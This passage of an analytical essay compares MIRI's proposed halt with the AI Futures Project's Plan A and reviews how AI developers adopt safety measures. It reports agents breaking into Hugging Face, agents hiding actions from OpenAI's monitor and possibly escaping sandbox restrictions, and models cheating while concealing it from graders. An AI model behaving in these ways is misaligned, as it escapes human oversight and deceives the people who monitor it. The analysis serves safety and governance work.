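Progress also has to be reversible. Without some safeguard, companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Each country would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres, either by using kill switches or by striking centres built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a strike would be less likely to start a war. Destroying the centres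 could remove the extra chips but not whatever researchers had learned about building AI in the meantime, so a new race would still start from a more advanced position.

### How publication would make adoption part of the deal

MIRI's halt doesn't require anyone to adopt an alignment method, because it bans the systems that would need one. Plan A lets companies keep building, so it has to make sure they apply the agreed methods. It does this mainly through what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would publish nearly all their frontier research, including code, experiments and training methods. The trained models and some of the data would stay secret. Anyone could rent computing power in the research data centres and run experiments on a model while its developer was still training it. Separate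 data centres would serve customers and protect their privacy.

The rival that refused a slow alignment method in the earlier example would accept it if all its competitors accepted the same delay. But it would need to verify that they were using the method, which its own engineers could do if the competitors published their code and training records.

Publishing research also reduces what a company can gain by compromising on safety. The supplement's example is "neuralese", a way for AI to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in written words. Many researchers would like to keep AI reasoning readable because it helps them catch misbehaviour, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company that tried neuralese would give up readable reasoning for an advantage that everyone else could copy immediately.

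This incentive is weaker than it sounds, since a company can profit from being first even if others copy it later. A commenter on the release post reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, had accepted a similar point on a podcast and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulation.

The benefit for enforcement is easier to believe. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, argues that checking compliance would become almost trivial because outsiders could look for themselves. The post contrasts this with METR's recent study of risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify every question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR staff could see and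 discuss all the information. A regulator working under those conditions could easily miss a badly applied alignment method.

However, outsiders who can see that a company has applied a method still don't know whether it works. The supplement acknowledges that companies might also avoid safety tests whose results would publicly embarrass them.

#### What inspectors can already check

Inspectors are closer to being able to verify a halt than good alignment work. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can check, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer uses it to train models or to run them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only such totals would not be enough. A company could stay within a limit on computation and still leave out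 the alignment method.

More detailed checks need equipment that Alexander says would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, with 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, researchers are now building the components and running pilots. These are good reasons to think the engineering is feasible, but nobody has tried the whole system against a government determined to cheat. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

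#### Who gains from the deal

Even if inspections worked perfectly, the countries would still have to agree on how much each gives up. Alexander thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it is behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms that attract China would make the deal hard for the United States to accept, because it would be handing over its algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up. Friedman also argues that China would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment.

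The scenario can't settle this, because it assumes a wise American government and only the other countries are meant to behave realistically. The transparency supplement predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would object. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, since much Chinese progress builds on American work. That would make a first step easier, but it wouldn't persuade the US government to publish everything.

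| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None | Allowed, under a rising ceiling |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned | Slowed by regulators and published |
| Role of AI in alignment research | Limited to existing or small models | Expert-level AI does most of it |
| Expected length | Potentially decades | About ten years |
| What inspectors must establish | That nobody is training large models | How each company trains its models |

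### Whether an agreement only postpones the problem

Critics of automated alignment research say that it leaves coordination for later. Supporters can reply that an international agreement has a similar weakness, because it postpones solving alignment. If the treaty collapses before anyone has solved it, the AI race resumes and the danger remains.

The risk that the treaty collapses depends on how long it must last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90% chance of surviving for two years, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty. The historical record doesn't give a reliable rate. Alexander points out that the main series of American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

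The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism and bases its plan on it. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would be too short to solve alignment, and that human researchers alone would probably fail even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could succeed within a few years. Plan A therefore keeps the agreement short by automating research, which the agreement is meant to make safer.

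MIRI's halt would rule out most of that help, so it would probably have to last longer. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but that leaders should prepare for a long one. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, someone who favours a longer pause suggested using it to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment themselves. One of the scenario's authors doubted that such enhancement could reach most of the population even in 60 years.

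#### Deciding when to resume

A treaty also needs a rule for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A single, internationally monitored project does the further development.

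The draft treaty leaves the details open. The procedure matters as much as the conditions for ending the halt, because the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, acts only by consensus. If one country thinks alignment is solved and the other doesn't, the halt continues, which is the safer outcome. But the same rule applies to tightening the limits. The head of the technical body can lower them for 30 days in an emergency, after which either country can let the old limits return. If algorithms keep improving, a single veto could slowly make the treaty useless.

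Plan A has no fixed end date either. According to 80,000 Hours, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and Alexander says that if trustworthy AIs asked for until 2100, people should give them that long. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing, but not how they would decide what to allow. This gap is serious because AI systems would produce much of the evidence that alignment was solved, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that such evidence could be convincing but wrong.

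One commenter on the release post imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new technique and its model seems slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints about other matters. By the time anyone is worried, several companies have copied the technique, and a president has to decide whether to threaten a crisis over a small change in a safety score. The commenter thought rules of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

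Even a rational government should sometimes resume AI development before it is certain that doing so is safe, because the treaty could collapse while it waits. Suppose that resuming today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, each further year of research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, and a collapse of the treaty would start a race with a 60% risk. If the treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk from resuming falls to about 12.5%, which takes seven years. If the chance of collapse is 1%, it is worth waiting 13 years, until the risk is below 3%. With a more stable treaty, governments can therefore demand much better evidence of safety before they resume.

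#### Cheaper algorithms

MIRI's proposal would stop people from looking for better algorithms, while Plan A would publish them and rely on regulators to slow the search. The transparency supplement estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under full publication, compared with about 47% if companies released only filtered reports and about 14% if researchers couldn't leave the data centre. It calls these very rough guesses and still recommends publication, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

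A commenter on the release post argued that this could be fatal, because researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that ordinary hardware could run a superintelligence. Byrnes expects such a breakthrough. The commenter wanted to restrict the knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter limits on research if people supported them, but feared that the limits would damage public debate about the risks.

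If Byrnes is right about how little hardware superintelligence needs, neither proposal is safe. A research ban would probably delay the discovery of how to build it, but once that discovery was made, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could do this, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

#### Secret projects and open defection

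Ordinary progress in algorithms would also help a country that hides some of its chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of open problems, quotes the team's estimate that China could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. According to Alexander, the team calculated that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

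Whether the deal could last that decade depends on how much regulators can slow algorithmic progress. A project that hid 1% of the world's chips and could use every new algorithm would need algorithms 100 times as efficient to do as much as all the world's chips could do at the start of the deal. That would take about four years at the historical rate of improvement, a little over eight if regulators halved the pace, and about 17 if they cut it to a quarter. So if the commenter is right that regulators can't do better than halve the pace, the decade that Plan A needs looks too long. This calculation ignores the chance that spies find the project. It also assumes that the hidden chips keep working, though the same commenter believed that most would break down after about five years.

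The commenter preferred to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement. The author who replied thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country a much bigger advantage if nobody else had any. *Additional research for Plan A* also takes seriously a version that limits computing power more than algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

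A country may also leave the agreement openly. Another commenter argued that each side can always gain power by building an AI slightly beyond the agreed limit, however dangerous it thinks AI is. This is true if the AI stays under control and the other side can't respond. Plan A tries to make a response possible by giving the other side the means to destroy the new data centres. MIRI's draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on unspecified action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

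### Automation and agreement together

AI systems could make an agreement easier to enforce. Under Plan A, a member of the public could ask an AI to search a data centre's internal records and report what it found. AIs from other companies and countries would watch the expert-level systems at work and refer anything suspicious to people. The AI Futures Project also wants more research into AI auditors that could inspect private material without exposing it.

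The closest evidence on AI auditors comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI monitor checked other AIs' code for broken rules, which is much of what an auditor would have to do. But a government would try harder to hide what it was doing than those AIs did. Each country would also distrust an auditor that the other had trained, so both would probably need their own. An AI auditor can examine only the data centres it has access to, so spies and inspectors would still do most of the searching for hidden chips.

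An agreement would in turn help automated research. A shared ceiling on capability would free much of the AI labour that competing companies would otherwise spend on capability research. Publication would also let alignment researchers outside the leading companies work on the newest models, which most of them can't do today. Nobody has tested either effect at this scale, but both follow directly from how the agreement would work.

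Optimism about automated research could make governments less willing to sign an agreement. In Carlsmith's example of two racing countries, each would wait if its rival did, as long as it valued shared power more than about 0.56 times as much as winning. If leaders come to believe that automated research will cut the extinction risk of building superintelligence first from 50% to 20%, that threshold rises to about 0.89, and far fewer governments would choose to wait. This can happen even if the research is sound, because it depends only on leaders expecting the research to succeed.

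But automated research could also reduce how long governments have to commit to an agreement, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because it distrusted China, and he did not mention faith in automated research. For him at least, better inspections might matter more than gloomier forecasts about automated research.

Governments could start preparing those inspections without deciding who is right about alignment. MIRI's draft includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare for verification. Harack thinks such early work can lower the cost of a later agreement and ease the security concerns blocking it. If the equipment takes one to two years to develop, a government that waits to see whether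 automated research succeeds may be unable to enforce a pause when it finds it needs one.

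## Whether developers have adopted each other's safety measures

Until governments can carry out inspections like these, a safety measure will spread only if developers choose to copy it or a national law makes them. Nearly every plan for ending the danger relies at some point on measures spreading in one of these ways, and by December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about how they spread. Developers have quickly copied a measure that also improved their products. Measures that only slowed them down or made them reveal more have spread slowly and in weaker forms, and companies have withdrawn some of their strongest promises.

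### A measure that also improved the product

Training on human feedback began as alignment research, and developers around the world now use it. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

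In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, showed the commercial value of this training. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave any company that wanted to sell a chatbot a strong reason to copy the method. No law or agreement required it, but Meta and Alibaba both described using it in 2023, and DeepSeek trained R1 partly on human preferences in 2025.

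This suggests that developers would adopt other alignment methods that customers notice and like. It is much weaker evidence that they would adopt a method that delays a release by three months. The companies copied the training because it made models more useful, and its effect on safety is mixed. A model that learns to please people can learn to flatter them, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it also becomes more helpful to attackers.

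Amodei expects competition for staff, part of what he calls a "race to the top", to spread even practices that don't improve the product. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but he is judging his own strategy, and he gives no example, calling the practice only "X". He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

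In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that recruits can have this effect but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. By trying to lead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices, and thezvi believes that even the best practices are inadequate.

### The promise to pause

A company that pauses bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic nevertheless promised to pause under certain conditions in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

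Other companies soon wrote similar policies. Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety and security plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment. Companies had therefore adopted even the most demanding commitment in writing, though it requires very little of them until those conditions are met.

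As models became more capable, companies loosened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

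Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. These could help outsiders judge what Anthropic is doing but don't commit it to stop. According to Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

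Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since in the earlier example with five developers, the total risk falls only from 67% to 59% if the leader stops and nobody follows. But rivals could also match the old promise, and critics could hold Anthropic to it. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some even consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

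The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, some by making the promise depend on what competitors do.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But no company offered to go first. The companies wanted several well-funded developers, including some in the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They didn't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Even willing companies could fail to agree on such terms. If nine developers each had an independent 90% chance of accepting, there would be only a 39% chance that all nine would accept.

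#### Pauses without a promise

Companies have stopped some work in 2026 even though they had weakened their promises to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic has delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

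These delays are expensive, and they are some of the best evidence that a company will slow down without a law requiring it. But OpenAI acted after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and a company that has just lost control of its systems has selfish reasons to stop and repair them. The pauses on record also lasted only weeks or months.

Anthropic's delay is more encouraging, because the break-in happened at another company. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic's response is roughly what Christiano hopes a demonstration of danger will produce, though Anthropic had found similar, less severe incidents of its own and was already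 more worried than most of its competitors.

### Letting outsiders in

Amodei also proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

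Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse any specific policy.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI told the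 researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they didn't verify the fixes.

Two outsiders found serious weaknesses in three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators in. But evaluators also learn how a company's systems work and where they are weak, and companies worry that this knowledge will reach their rivals. During the pilot, OpenAI escorted the researchers and made them use OpenAI devices that never left the building.

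In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo published, which are considerably better than the pilot's.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two researchers | Six people |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months |
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports giving methods, conclusions and limitations |
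| What OpenAI can remove | Sensitive information, and the evaluators cannot independently disclose what it removed | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI decides what each team receives based on what that team's assessment needs, whereas an employee can come across problems nobody thought to look for.

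Anthropic's example seems to have influenced OpenAI, since Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei's. A burdensome measure can therefore spread without a law requiring it. But OpenAI adopted a narrower version than it had promised, and it was experimenting with outside evaluators before Amodei wrote his essay.

### Safety cases and readable reasoning

OpenAI's evaluators will help test its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. They are useful because the developer has to state every claim its confidence depends on, so critics can challenge each one.

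Apollo's assessment shows how this could work for an AI that might secretly act against its developer. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke it into doing so.
- It has not attempted to do so during use inside the company.
- If it planned to do so, a monitor could detect the reasoning behind the plan.

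The claims support one another, but they can also fail together. If the model can hide its reasoning, a clean record inside the company is much weaker evidence, because the company may have missed the model's attempts to misbehave.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes September guidelines in which OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In a November post, OpenAI said it had introduced them. Each stage of development needs a safety review before the next can begin, but OpenAI makes the final decision itself.

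The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a task and then cheats, and a grader reads the reasoning and lowers its score. The model can then learn to score higher either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. In the second case, people would lose a warning that it plans to cheat. OpenAI therefore lets separate monitors read the reasoning but keeps it from the graders whose scores are used to train the model.

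This rule is easier to follow than a pause, and another developer could copy it after reading one sentence. But a developer that follows it can't grade the reasoning, which could remove text it doesn't want users to see. DeepSeek did the opposite, according to its 2025 report on R1. When it trained R1 to be harmless, it judged the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. DeepSeek published the report well before OpenAI's guidelines, so the report doesn't show that it would reject them now. Still, the example shows that two developers can adopt conflicting practices that both sound like safety measures.

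### What the other developers have done

The AI Safety Index is the broadest recent comparison of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades run from A+ to F.

| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Has it published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
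| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not a full one |

A safety framework, like Anthropic's policy, sets out how a company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. Five of the nine companies have published one and continued to update it. But no company earned better than a D+ for existential safety, a grade that covers strategy, monitoring and research for preventing the worst outcomes. Companies have therefore adopted the frameworks much more widely than the practices the frameworks are supposed to guarantee.

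Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which includes provisions on loss of control. It also pays people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the Future of Life Institute wants Meta to set measurable limits and set up audits to check whether it follows the framework.

xAI has a framework too, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. A framework like that would not stop a launch. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

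The Chinese developers differ more than their grades suggest. Z.ai has built some safety research into its products and has ways to respond to incidents. Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about how often its models show misaligned behaviour. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published frameworks. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and criticises the companies for leaving existential safety to the government. If the institute is right, a change in Chinese regulation could alter the behaviour of all three much faster than persuading each company separately.

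The grades have limits as evidence about adoption. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restraint in AI development and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its experts weighted the indicators using their own judgement. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey, so some of the other companies may do more than outsiders can see. The evidence also ends before the Hugging Face break-in and the agreements with embedded evaluators. But grading error cannot easily explain missing frameworks and vague stopping rules, since both are meant to be public.

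There was no comparable survey of which companies hide their models' reasoning from graders or write safety cases for training. Outsiders usually learn about these internal practices only if the developer describes them. A careful company would have the same difficulty finding out whether its rivals had copied its methods.

### What the law requires

The law has made some safety measures less voluntary, mainly assessing and disclosing risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature is weak evidence of good practice, since Mistral signed but finished last in the institute's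 comparison.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. According to Lawfare, the main duties in both states apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a transparency bill.

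These laws have already changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the California act and the European code. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models the company uses only internally, where the danger is that they might get around human oversight. Internal use matters because the Hugging Face agents were running in an evaluation, not serving customers.

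The European, California and New York rules don't require developers to use a particular alignment method, and neither would a transparency bill like the one in Illinois. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a poor framework and following it. Legislators have a sensible reason not to name a method, because nobody has shown that any current one would work on superintelligence. But even if researchers found one that would, these laws alone wouldn't make anyone use it. In Europe, regulators might be able to argue that a developer who ignored a proven method had failed to reduce its systemic risks.

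The penalties may also be too small to change an expensive decision. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. The smallest company subject to the main duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so paying the fine is cheaper than a three-month delay that loses even a few days' revenue. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, enough to outweigh a modest alignment tax if it expects to be caught.

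Amodei now considers transparency laws insufficient. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers such as loss of control, and a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. In his November essay, he also calls for legal requirements for embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such laws could make developers adopt safety methods without specifying which ones, because each developer would have to find a method that passed the tests. The laws' value would depend on whether the tests could detect a misaligned model that was trying to pass.

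Companies may resist such rules even while their leaders ask for restraint. In a post that Axios quoted, Alex Bores, a New York legislator critical of the industry, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI has responded to such criticism by pointing to safeguards it is developing before any government requires them.

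### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement that cannot be enforced in court, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

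The accord still gave companies a common standard that critics can use to judge them. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. thezvi regards this as plausible but worrying, because OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. A shared standard can get careless companies to improve, but it can also help a company that promised more to justify doing less.

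The accord includes xAI and Meta, which had weaker safety records than the three leaders, but no Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments have dealt with each other outside the accord. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his November essay, Amodei credited the White House with setting up the reporting channel and encouraging further cooperation.

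A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's runaway agents attacked the other's networks and the attack looked like a military operation. It could also spread evidence of danger, if each side believed the other's reports. But it wouldn't require either country to adopt a safety measure. Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with tighter limits on what China can obtain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for chip controls, stronger protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on American models' outputs without permission. A company that follows this advice must decide which parts of its alignment research would make a Chinese rival safer without making it much stronger.

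### How nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Nuclear powers have faced a similar decision. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with other countries, including rivals, by comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and Pakistan. The United States had a selfish reason to help, because a nuclear weapon that was stolen or set off by accident could kill Americans no matter whose it was.

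Ding argues that goodwill and a shared interest aren't always enough, because much depends on the technology. A speech or a document can convey a simple idea, but a complex system also requires practical knowledge that experts pass on by working together. They can do this only if both sides trust them not to steal or reveal secrets.

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962 an American defence official described the principle in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. The idea was simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own locks without American blueprints.

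Protecting Russia's nuclear material in the 1990s was much harder. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many sites had inadequate guards and inventories, and each needed its own combination of equipment, accounting and training. American and Russian weapons scientists had already begun visiting each other's laboratories, and they used the relationships they had formed to improve security together.

American nuclear cooperation with China started well but didn't last. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to the field and was eager to learn, while the Americans were eager to resume scientific ties that the 1949 revolution had cut. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s, but the exchange collapsed by the end of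 the decade amid American accusations of espionage. Civilian cooperation later revived, and in 2016 the countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The recipient of safety help may be suspicious too. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to help guard its nuclear arsenal, but Pakistan kept American experts away from its most sensitive sites because it feared they would learn where the weapons were or how to disable them.

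Ding's distinction applies to AI. The rule about keeping reasoning away from graders is like the code lock, because a rival can understand it from a short description. Making a convincing safety case is more like securing a Russian nuclear site, because it requires close knowledge of how a particular company trains and monitors its models. If a careful company sent engineers to help, the rival would worry about what they might learn. OpenAI's escorts and restricted devices show how strong this worry is even when the visitors come from a nonprofit. Sharing complex methods with a Chinese company would probably first require years of contact between researchers. Governments would have to permit that contact while restricting much of the rest of the trade in AI.

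The comparison is too optimistic in some respects. A technique for controlling AI can make it more useful, as training on human feedback did, whereas a code lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The lock also doesn't put a country behind in an arms race. A country's leaders have an obvious reason to want one, since they don't want their officers firing weapons without permission, but an AI developer may doubt that its system would ever disobey. American engineers could test a lock before they told anyone about it, but no one has been able to test an alignment method on a superintelligence.

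AI companies, however, have some advantages over nuclear powers in sharing safety measures. Their researchers publish papers, change jobs and use one another's open models, so simple safety ideas can spread without any government deciding to share them. Developers have also copied one another's methods many times, though mostly when they expected to profit from it.
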